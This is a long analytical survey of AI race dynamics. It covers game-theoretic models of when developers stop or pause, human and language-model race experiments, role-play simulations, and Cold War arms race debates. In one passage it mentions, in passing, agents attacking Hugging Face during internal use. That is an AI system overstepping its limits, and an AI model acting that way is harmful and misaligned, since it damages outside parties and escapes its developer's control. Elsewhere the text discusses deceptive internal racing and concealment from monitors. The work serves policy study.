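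The paper's example uses h = 1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and r = 0.1, which gives a maximum lag of 15 units of time. This is surprisingly long, since a disaster would arrive after one unit on average if the firms kept racing. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current profit per unit of time, while an immediate stop by both firms is worth 10 times that profit, so even a small chance that the news arrives early makes stopping first worthwhile. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the maximum lag falls to 7.

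When the lag is long, the firms might race endlessly, or they might both stop at a date they both expect, in which case neither has to wait for news of the other.

A shorter lag prevents endless racing, but each firm would still prefer to stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until it learns of the first stop and so ends up with slightly better technology. The result is a war of attrition, in which each firm delays in the hope that the other will stop first. These delays are limited, because the advantage of stopping second shrinks as the lag gets shorter, while the loss to both firms from each moment of delay stays the same. In the paper's example, delaying for one average lag lowers a firm's payoff by about as much as stopping second would raise it. Under fairly general conditions, the expected overshoot beyond the upper threshold is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

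### When a rival might never stop

The firms described above may be slow to learn what a rival has done, but they know it would be willing to stop in the right circumstances. In the last part of the paper, each firm thinks its rival might be what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy" type, which never stops. A company whose pace came entirely from its own goals might look like this type to a competitor, even if it had good reasons for continuing. In this part of the model, trust means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

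The hazard here is high enough from the start that two firms with complete trust in each other would stop immediately. One firm could stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears, or both could stop on a date they both expect, without waiting for confirmation. Stopping on a common date usually takes less trust because, if the rival is willing, there is no period in which only one firm has stopped.

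This gives three zones of trust:

- With low trust, firms race forever in every equilibrium, even if both would in fact have been willing to stop.
- With medium trust, stopping immediately on a common date and racing forever are both equilibria, but no firm will stop first.
- With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race until it heard the news, and endless racing between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust rises.

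The boundaries between the trust zones are low in the paper's example. With an average detection lag of 2 units, trust is low if a firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, medium up to about 17 percent and high above that. Some trust is always necessary for firms to stop. Even with instant detection, they race forever if they put that chance below about 5 percent. This minimum rises to about 13 percent if the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1.

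At some levels of trust, faster detection can at first make stopping harder, because it gives a firm a less risky way to cheat on a common stopping date. Instead of stopping as expected, the firm can keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. When detection is slow, waiting for confirmation exposes the firm to the hazard for a long time. Faster detection shortens that exposure, so more firms are tempted to wait, and if both rivals wait, neither stops.

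The table applies the paper's formulas to firms that put the odds of their rival being willing to stop at 9 to 100, a chance of about 8.3 percent. If a firm stops and its rival never does, the firm loses about 0.44 times its current profit compared with racing. For stopping to be worthwhile at these odds, the firm must gain at least 4.8 times its current profit if the rival is willing to stop.

| Average detection lag | Gain from stopping on the common date instead of waiting for confirmation, if the rival is willing | Gain from stopping first instead of racing forever, if the rival is willing | What happens |
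|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 | 1.0 | Firms may stop together or race forever |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | Firms race forever |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

Stopping on a common date meets the requirement when the lag is 4, but when the lag is 1, neither that nor stopping first does. The lag must fall to about 0.56 before news travels fast enough for the firm that stops first to benefit.

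Even then, two willing firms may race forever. With a lag of 0.5, this level of trust is only just above the boundary of the high zone, so the paper's upper limit on the probability of an endless race is still about 90 percent. The limit falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing, so it would be 25 percent if those odds were twice the boundary value.

### Pausing and resuming

Real developers can restart after stopping. Anthropic's six-week delay, for instance, had an end date when Amodei announced it. The upper threshold in *Racing to Ruin* relies on a stop being permanent, so it no longer holds if firms can resume. Fudenberg and Koh took up this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026).

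In this model, each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed s, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard that stays constant or rises as the gap widens. The hazard continues even while the firms pause, until the threshold catches up with the leading firm.

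If both firms move along the safety threshold at speed s, which the paper calls pacing, they never face any danger. Whether they pace depends on the effective hazard. The hazard changes during a race, and the effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the safety threshold worth the same to the firms as the actual race.

| Effective hazard | With a = 2, b = 1 and s = 0.5 | What the firms can settle into |
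|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − s)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − s)a | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

As before, a is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress and b is the loss from its rival's. A racing firm gains 1 − s more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If both race, the loss from the rival's progress offsets part of each firm's gain, so racing adds (1 − s)(a − b) to each firm's profit growth. When the hazard is lower than this, both firms would rather race together than pace together, and neither could make the other slow down.

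The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival races whatever the leader does. By slowing to speed s, the leader gives up (1 − s)a of profit growth, and the rival does not slow in return. If the hazard is above that amount, the leader slows down anyway, at least briefly, so the racing cannot continue forever.

Between the two limits, each firm races if it expects its rival to race and paces if it expects its rival to pace. This region is (1 − s)b wide, so it would disappear if a rival's progress did not harm the firm.

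Faster safety progress (a higher s) favours pacing because a pacing firm gives up less growth. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold. At s = 0.5, firms may race or pace, but at s = 0.75, the upper limit falls to 0.5 and only pacing remains possible. A higher hazard and greater patience also favour pacing.

### The leader waits

When one firm is ahead, the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has the follower race at full speed until it catches up. The leader may advance for a while, but then it slows to the speed of safety, or pauses if it is already above the safety threshold, until its rival draws level. The two then move together.

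A strategy meant to produce restraint can still have the follower race, because only the leading firm's capability creates danger in this model. The follower adds no danger while it catches up, and catching up quickly shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to slow down.

In the paper's example, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, at a level of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. The effective hazard is 0.9, so the firms are in the middle region. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 and the follower races at 1, they draw level after 0.2 units of time. The paper gives two of the following payoffs to the leader, as multiples of its initial profit flow, and its formulas imply the payoff for pacing:

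- 0.345 if it races from the start
- 0.370 if it slows down and the follower paces after catching up
- 0.340 if it slows down, the follower races on and the leader then resumes racing too

The leader therefore gains about 7 percent if the follower joins in and loses about 1.5 percent if it does not. On those figures, slowing down would be worth the risk for a leader that saw even a one in five chance of the follower joining in. The loss is small because the leader gives up a small lead and can resume racing for the rest of the time.

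Until the firms draw level, however, the follower does the same thing whether or not it intends to pace. So if a leading developer pauses and its nearest rival keeps going at full speed, only what the rival does after catching up can show whether the pause has failed.

If safety is far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth while the hazard continues. Even two evenly matched firms keep racing if they are too far above the threshold. A pause is therefore easier to sustain before capabilities have run far ahead of safety.

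### Hidden internal capabilities

Developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they have released. In the last version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. Profits and danger also begin only at deployment. (The danger from internal use, which OpenAI's agents demonstrated in July when they attacked Hugging Face, is therefore missing here.)

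The lag lets a firm cheat by pretending to pace while racing internally. Its rival finds out only when the first of the faster models appears, and by then the firm has built a lead of (1 − s) × the lag. The rival can respond by racing, but it cannot undo that lead.

If the hazard is in the lowest region, the firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag. If it is in the highest region, they can sustain pacing at every lag, because each would be willing to pace even without the threat of a response. In between, they can sustain pacing only if the lag is below a maximum. Suppose again that a = 2, b = 1 and s = 0.5, that the discount rate is 3, as in the paper's example, and that the hazard is constant above the threshold. The maximum lag is then 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. A 50% higher hazard therefore allows a lag about seven times as long, though the time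 units do not correspond to calendar time. Joint racing is possible at every lag, even when pacing is also possible.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests embedded evaluators as a remedy. These are outside experts who track a developer's progress from within, and the paper mentions METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as a possible candidate. In this model, shortening the lag never harms pacing, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it could destroy a common stop. The results differ because firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* never suspect that their rival might refuse to pace whatever the conditions, so they don't need to wait for proof.

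How quickly firms need to notice and respond to a violation may also change during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause. After two years, catching up secretly would take less than six months, so the leader would have much less time to notice and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer sustainable after about 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The numbers are illustrative, but monitoring that is fast enough when a pause begins could later become too slow.

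### What an outsider would have to measure

To tell which region applies to real developers, an outsider would first need to know how much a firm's profits grow when its own models improve, and how much they fall when a rival's do. Revenue before and after major releases would give some indication, but firms decide based on the profits they expect from future models.

The hazard is harder to establish. The relevant figure is the risk that the firms' leaders believe they face, since they act on their beliefs. The models count only the profits a firm would lose in a disaster, so leaders who also cared about harm to everyone else would be more willing to pace development.

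Estimates of the hazard are too imprecise to show whether it lies in the middle region. In the example with a = 2 and b = 1, the region's upper limit is only twice its lower limit, but the 75 and 25 percent risks of catastrophe that Gan considers correspond to total hazards that differ almost fivefold. The middle region would be wider if rivalry were more intense. If a rival's progress cancelled nine tenths of what a firm gained from its own progress, the upper limit would be ten times the lower one, and a rough estimate might be enough to tell whether the hazard lies between them.

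An outsider would also need to compare how fast safety advances with the fastest that capability could advance, but nobody has a common scale for the two. The outsider could estimate the detection lag more easily, at least after the fact, from the time between a developer first having a model internally and its rivals learning what it could do.

In the middle region, the same conditions support both racing and pacing, so even perfect measurements would not be enough to predict which occurs. The outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Developers that are racing would not necessarily refuse to pace, since they may be in the middle region and racing only because they expect each other to race. It would be more informative to observe two developers that have drawn level after the leader slowed down and can verify each other's internal progress.

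An outsider would also have to know whether danger comes mainly from developing more capable systems or from having them. In *Racing to Ruin*, a stop ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger persists after a stop, a firm compares its profit growth with the increase in the hazard and no longer with its level. It stops when

growth rate of profit ≤ (increase in hazard per step) / (discount rate + hazard)

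In the invented illustration, the hazard is 0.18 at a level of 3.0 and rises by 0.04 per level. If the hazard persists and the discount rate is 0.1, the firm continues as long as its profits grow by more than 0.14, compared with 0.18 in the original version. Raising the hazard by 0.10 at every level increases the required growth to 0.28 in the original version, so the firm stops sooner. If the hazard persists, the same change lowers the required growth to about 0.11, so the firm continues for longer, because it is already likely to lose everything and a little more risk reduces its expected profits by less. Warnings about a danger that is already present could therefore encourage racing, while warnings about the next step would discourage it.

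### More than two developers, and unequal ones

The central argument of *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each sees every stop immediately. The first firm stops at the threshold because it knows the rest will see it stop. The next stops for the same reason, and so on until only one firm is left, which has no reason to continue alone.

Fudenberg and Koh's results on lags and trust cover only two firms, and would probably be less favourable with more. Suppose a developer has three rivals and thinks that each has an independent 80 percent chance of being willing to stop. The chance that all three are willing is then only 51 percent, and in this model the danger remains if even one firm keeps going. Firms may also be more reckless to begin with when there are more of them, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found.

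Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that one firm's stop could even lead the others to race for longer. This could happen if firms just behind the leader also added to the hazard, because one firm's exit would then make continuing safer for the others. In both papers' models, the hazard depends only on the leading firm's capability.

The firms in both papers also differ only in their progress, if at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each with its own threshold of catastrophic risk above which it would pause even if its rival kept racing. In one of its cases, the frontrunner is likely to win but fears a catastrophe, so it pauses while the laggard races. A leader's pause might then show only that the leader had more to lose, and a follower with less at stake could continue after catching up.

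*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety advances at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. A developer that used a pause to do more safety research and published the results would bring the threshold closer for its rivals as well as itself. This could make pacing easier to sustain than it is in the model, but it would also let a rival that never meant to slow down go further before it was in danger.

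## Experiments and simulations of technology races

The models make different predictions about how a developer responds to a rival, partly because they assume different payoffs. In an experiment, the payoffs are fixed and known, so researchers can observe how people respond to them. The players are usually volunteers competing for small sums, so the results are a poor guide to how fast a company would go. The experiments are more useful for testing whether people speed up and slow down with a rival at all.

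### A two-player AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 0.2 probability of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average race should last nine rounds.

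The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

Unsafe choices made it more likely that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind faced no risk and kept the small earnings from each round.

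| Maximum risk | Expected earnings of each player if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings of each player if both always choose Unsafe | Share of Unsafe choices players actually made, from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks to predict Unsafe choices. They measured this before the race by having each player choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, but the choice of gamble did not predict how people raced.

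The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that players did not behave as the original model predicted. This group did choose Unsafe more often, but the comparison is weak because the groups were recruited at different times and differed in nationality. Of the players analysed, 69 percent in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that account for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite, the difference in choices is not statistically significant.

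### Reaction and habit

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. Their regressions use 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round on. Because they chose these analyses after seeing the data, the results are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

The clearest pattern is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest regression, the coefficient is 0.61, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8. A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe opponent would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one. (This figure is for players who had themselves just chosen Safe. The association is somewhat stronger for those who had just chosen Unsafe.)

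The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raises the odds of Unsafe by about a third, but this result is barely statistically significant. It is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect whatever the players chose in the previous round, the sign reverses, though that estimate is not significant either. Unsafe choices also put people ahead, so players inclined to choose Unsafe will often be leading and still choosing it, which can hide any tendency for people to take fewer risks when they lead.

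People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, even after controlling for the opponent's last choice and the gap between the players. The first choice could not be a reaction to the opponent's behaviour, because players had not yet seen any, so its link to later choices probably reflects a lasting tendency that players brought into the race. In Richardson's terms, this tendency would be part of g, the push that does not depend on the rival's speed, while the response to the opponent's choices would be k. The experiment therefore suggests that both are present in the same people.

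The evidence for the lasting tendency is modest, with an odds ratio of about 1.24 that falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The tendency might also come from rivalry rather than an internal driver. Someone may open with Unsafe, before the rival has moved, because they expect the rival to choose it, and they may keep expecting it in later rounds.

The link to the opponent's last choice is also less secure than it first appears. If one player always chooses Unsafe and the other copies, the first player's choices will match the copier's previous ones, even though the first player is not reacting to anything. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions cannot isolate cause and effect for this kind of reason. In their preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the opponent's choice falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical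 significance. All the regressions also leave most of the variation in individual choices unexplained.

### What a Safe opponent changes

If people become more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent does, they are also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent chooses Safe. Speeds in this game are therefore strategic complements, so restraint by one player should produce some restraint in the other.

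The amount of matching is probably small, though. A rough calculation, which ignores race position, treats the association as entirely causal and uses the simpler regression's average odds ratio of about 2.3. It implies that an opponent who always chose Safe would reduce a typical player's share of Unsafe choices from 58 to about 46 percent. The restrained opponent's speed would fall from 1.29 steps per round to 1, and the other player's from 1.29 to 1.23. This corresponds to a k of about 0.2, much closer to the self-driven world in the earlier example than to the reactive one, where k was 0.8.

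The game makes matching easier in some ways than it would be for AI developers. Players see each other's choices after every round, so the detection lag is as short as it can be. A lead of half a step wins the same prize as a lead of five steps, so a player slightly ahead of a Safe opponent gains little by going faster. By contrast, a company might gain many more customers from a large lead than from a small one.

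In other ways, the game makes restraint less attractive. One player's Unsafe choices do not endanger the other, whereas in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, a catastrophe at one developer harms all of them. Players in the experiment therefore cannot make themselves safer by persuading an opponent to slow down. Losing does make them safer, because only a winner or a tied player can suffer a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed four simple strategies and found that, at a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only stable one was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind and never faces the setback, but a company that came second in a race to a dangerous technology would not be protected in this way.

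Every participant also played against a rival for a prize that depended on finishing first, so we cannot tell how often people would have chosen Unsafe without competition. They might have done so often, because Unsafe pays more in every round. The results show that a player's speed varies somewhat with what the rival does, but not what share of that speed comes from rivalry. A more direct test of restraint would pair people with a scripted opponent that switched to Safe at a randomly chosen round.

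Applying these results to companies requires a further inference, because the players were individuals. Each player chose within two minutes and could reverse the choice in the next round. A developer's pace also depends on boards, investors, staff and data centres ordered long before, all of which would tend to make k smaller in the short run and g larger.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. In each round, a model received a written description of the rules and the state of the race and replied Safe or Unsafe. Separate software calculated the results, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had answered. Pham and colleagues compared seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the human players, using 60 records of play from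 each model. The table shows six of the seven models.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Most useful information for predicting a later Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Opponent's last choice (but see below) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
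| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its opponent's. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent, so it responded to risk much more than people did. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every level of risk.

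Claude Opus 5 is a good example of a common cause that looks like reaction. Its opponent's last choice predicts its next one very well, so it seems to be copying. But its opponent was another copy of Claude Opus 5, and both chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Each copy was responding to the same number in its instructions, and would have made much the same choices without seeing the other's. (The maximum risk barely affected human choices, so this particular common cause cannot explain the link between human opponents.)

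Instructions about character also had large effects on the models' choices. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive was anywhere from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the most cautious executive to the most risk-taking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This risk appetite is an internal driver that the experimenters wrote into the player. Among the human players, by contrast, risk appetite had almost no relation to choices.

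Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

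It is unclear how well any of the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main test of understanding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is not one of the seven compared. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Its play also changed with details that should not have mattered. When they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant Safe, but not if Q did. The seven may have understood more, but the main test does not show whether they did.

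The study is therefore weak evidence about how an AI company would behave, or even about how these models would behave if they advised one. It is more useful as a warning about method, because two players can go at the same average speed while following different rules, and the rules determine whether restraint spreads. People also differed from one another more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four rough types. About half tended to start aggressively and then respond to the opponent, 39 percent started cautiously, and only about 6 percent were mainly trying to catch up. A developer's rivals might be just as mixed, so one could match a pause while another ignored it.

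### Catching up or giving up

Economists ran experiments on patent races before researchers studied AI races in this way. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's theory that the leader tries harder than the follower and both ease off as the gap widens. Players decided how much to invest as the race went on, and investing improved their chances of progress but did not guarantee it.

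Most of the predictions about the gap between leader and follower failed. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as one player pulled ahead. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, as the theory predicts, but Zizzo found that investment generally rose with progress, for reasons he could not explain. If people work harder as the prize gets closer, two competitors near the end will both speed up without responding to each other.

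In a newer experiment, leaders and followers behaved more as theory predicts. Pairs of players in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) raced to a fixed level of knowledge, choosing no, low or high effort in each round. High effort cost more than three times as much as low effort. Tied players tried hardest, leaders came next and followers tried least.

Part of the difference probably comes from how uncertain the race is. Progress in Kassab and Xie's game depends only on what the players do, so a player two steps behind can calculate that the race is probably lost and save their money. In Zizzo's game, luck also plays a part, so a follower always has some chance of overtaking the leader.

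The cost of catching up also differs between these games and the AI race game. A follower in a patent race has to pay for extra effort immediately and loses that money if the effort fails. In the AI race game, Unsafe development pays more in every round and costs something only if the player ends up winning or tying. Followers would plausibly give up in a patent race but gamble in the AI race game. A real developer that falls behind might gamble if it can catch up cheaply by cutting its testing, or give up if it has to buy another data centre.

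Kassab and Xie also let knowledge spill over, so both players gained an extra point in any round in which both invested. Players invested more after gaining this point. They may have been reacting to the rival's effort or to the technical progress itself, and the same ambiguity arises when one AI developer learns from another's work.

They also describe two earlier experiments that bear on restraint. Silipo (2005) let players cooperate in choosing how much to invest. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but their cooperation broke down as they approached the finish. This partly supports the idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that restraint is easier once rivals have drawn level, although that model has no finish line. Aghion and colleagues (2018) varied the strength of competition and found that stronger competition made level firms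 invest more and trailing firms invest less.

### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents the reflections of three facilitators on 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. There are usually four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to divide its AI research effort and takes up to two policy actions that it devises itself, such as proposing a treaty or stealing a rival's model. Every team commits to its decisions before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator decides what happens.

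Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a race between the companies generally emerged. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority internally. Teams frequently reached the most powerful level of AI at the same time, and theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, through nationalisation or a partnership with companies. Deception was common even after teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

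These findings cover governments, negotiation and lies, which the two-player experiments leave out, but they are much harder to interpret. Facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred. They also designed and ran the game and judged its outcomes, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions.

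The players were not typical either. Most groups came through word of mouth among people interested in AI strategy and risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is widespread. Such players might be more willing to cooperate than real executives, since many already feared a catastrophe. They had probably also read that AI companies race, and might have acted out what they expected.

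The rules make several of the results more likely. The game places rival teams in a race-like setting and gives each its own victory conditions, so racing in the game is weak evidence of whether real developers would race without rivals. Half the usual teams are governments with wide powers, which makes government intervention easy to attempt.

Teams may also keep their research plans secret, so a company can promise to slow down but continue in secret. Pacing is fragile in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* for the same reason, because others can't reliably observe whether a rival is keeping its promises. Running the exercise with every research decision public would help to show how much of the deception and the difficulty in cooperating comes from the secrecy rule.

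## What studies of arms races between states found

Governments have left a much longer record than any experiment of how large organisations respond to a rival.

*Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) traces the term "arms race" to the nineteenth century. In 1908, the courtier Lord Esher demanded that Britain build two ships for every one Germany built, an explicit rule for responding to a rival. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that each nation's preparations lead others to take countermeasures. Richardson turned this view into an equation, and American officials revived it in the 1960s to explain the nuclear competition with the Soviet Union.

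### McNamara's speech

On 18 September 1967, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told editors and publishers that the two superpowers influenced each other's plans, whatever either intended. He said that actions by either side, "or even realistically potential actions", trigger reactions by the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race. Michael Krepon reproduces the main passage in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

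Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. McNamara argued that if the United States built a heavy ABM system, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out, according to the University of Toronto's *18 September 1967*. Both countries would then have spent more without becoming safer.

Uncertainty makes this worse. In the same speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), McNamara said that planners must assume "a worst plausible case". Weapons take years to build, so a government has to prepare for what its rival might have by the time its own are ready. If both governments prepare for the worst, each gives the other a reason to build more. McNamara had planned this way himself in December 1962, when he advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it".

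George Rathjens of MIT defended the idea in "The Dynamics of the Arms Race" (*Scientific American*, 1969), where he warned that recent decisions by the United States and the Soviet Union might leave both less secure. He thought they could break the chain of reactions only by reducing their uncertainty about each other's intentions and capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about knowing a rival's capabilities, but their model leaves out the exaggerated fears that worried Rathjens.

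McNamara's speech, which made the action-reaction account famous, also contains much of the case for internal drivers. He spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons development, in which a system that works attracts pressure from many directions to buy more of it than is prudent. After arguing against a heavy ABM system, he announced a lighter one, officially aimed at China but adopted partly because of domestic politics. A U.S. State Department history records that he had privately advised President Johnson against deployment, even though he expected that Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full system.

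The Soviet leadership may not have seen the competition the same way. According to the National Security Archive (2021), Premier Alexei Kosygin was bemused when McNamara explained to him in June 1967 why missile defences were destabilising. A government that considers its own defences harmless may not expect a rival to react to them.

### Wohlstetter's challenge

By the early 1970s, many critics of American defence policy believed that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet plans, built too much in response and forced the Soviet Union to follow. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked the claim about overestimation in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared the long-term forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers in American defence secretaries' annual statements since 1962 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates.

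| Soviet weapon | Number of forecasts | Forecasts with a midpoint above the actual number | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the top of the forecast range reached the actual number in only nine of the 51 cases. These figures understate the error, because many of the missiles already existed or were under construction when the forecasters made their predictions. If we count only missiles started after the forecasts, the Soviet Union added about three times as many intercontinental missiles as the midpoint forecast and twice as many submarine-launched ones.

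The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent ones would be, because they overlap and come from one department's judgments about a few Soviet programmes. They also begin just after the "missile gap", a period around 1960 when Americans expected far more Soviet intercontinental missiles than appeared. Wohlstetter thinks embarrassment over this mistake pushed officials towards underestimating. He adds that during the missile gap the United States underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles, which mainly threatened Europe, by about as much as it overestimated the intercontinental ones. His data refute the claim that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, but they don't show how it responded to the threats it did expect.

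In *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter reports that the American budget for strategic forces exceeded 19 billion dollars in each of its three peak years between 1956 and 1961, measured in 1974 dollars. By 1974 it had fallen to 6.77 billion, an average decline of about 8 percent a year from 1961. Over the same period the Soviet Union built quickly, and its intercontinental missile launchers rose from 340 to 720 in a single year. Wohlstetter wrote that there could be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*.

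But Richardson's equation can produce a cut on one side and a build-up on the other even if both sides react strongly. Suppose two countries follow the rule for the reactive world, with k = 0.8, a = 1 and g = 1, and one starts at 10 and the other at 1. The better-armed country's arms change at a rate of 0.8 × 1 − 10 + 1 = −8.2, so it cuts back. The other country's change at 0.8 × 10 − 1 + 1 = 8, so it builds. Both eventually settle at 5. In the self-driven world, where k = 0 and g = 5, the better-armed country also cuts back while the other builds. Wohlstetter's budgets therefore count against an endless upward spiral, which requires k to be larger than a, but they don't show that the two countries ignored each other.

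His two findings are also in tension. If American officials expected few new Soviet missiles, their failure to build more of their own is weak evidence that they would not have responded to a larger threat. If the United States had added 0.9 missiles for each new Soviet missile it expected, a comparison of actual deployments would show only 0.3 new American missiles for each new Soviet one, because the Soviet Union built about three times as many as expected.

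The choice of measure also matters. Between 1958–60 and 1972, the number of American offensive strategic warheads rose by about half, while their average explosive yield fell to less than a quarter and missiles became much more accurate. Wohlstetter chose spending because most arms race theorists said it was accelerating, but a country can spend less on its forces and still improve their ability to destroy particular targets.

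### When reacting means doing less

Wohlstetter's further objection does not depend on his data. A government that expects a larger threat may decide that responding would be futile. The growing Soviet missile force was McNamara's main reason for not building a heavy ABM system. A low estimate of the threat can also encourage spending. In the 1950s, the United States built huge defences against bombers, partly because the influential early studies assumed that it would not face intercontinental missiles until the late 1960s. In both cases, the United States had less reason to spend on defences when it expected Soviet offensive forces to be stronger.

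Wohlstetter wrote that the action-reaction phenomenon is a "portentous tautology" if "reaction" covers cuts as well as increases. The theory then fits anything a government does. To be testable, the theory must specify in advance which moves should make a rival build more and which should make it build less.

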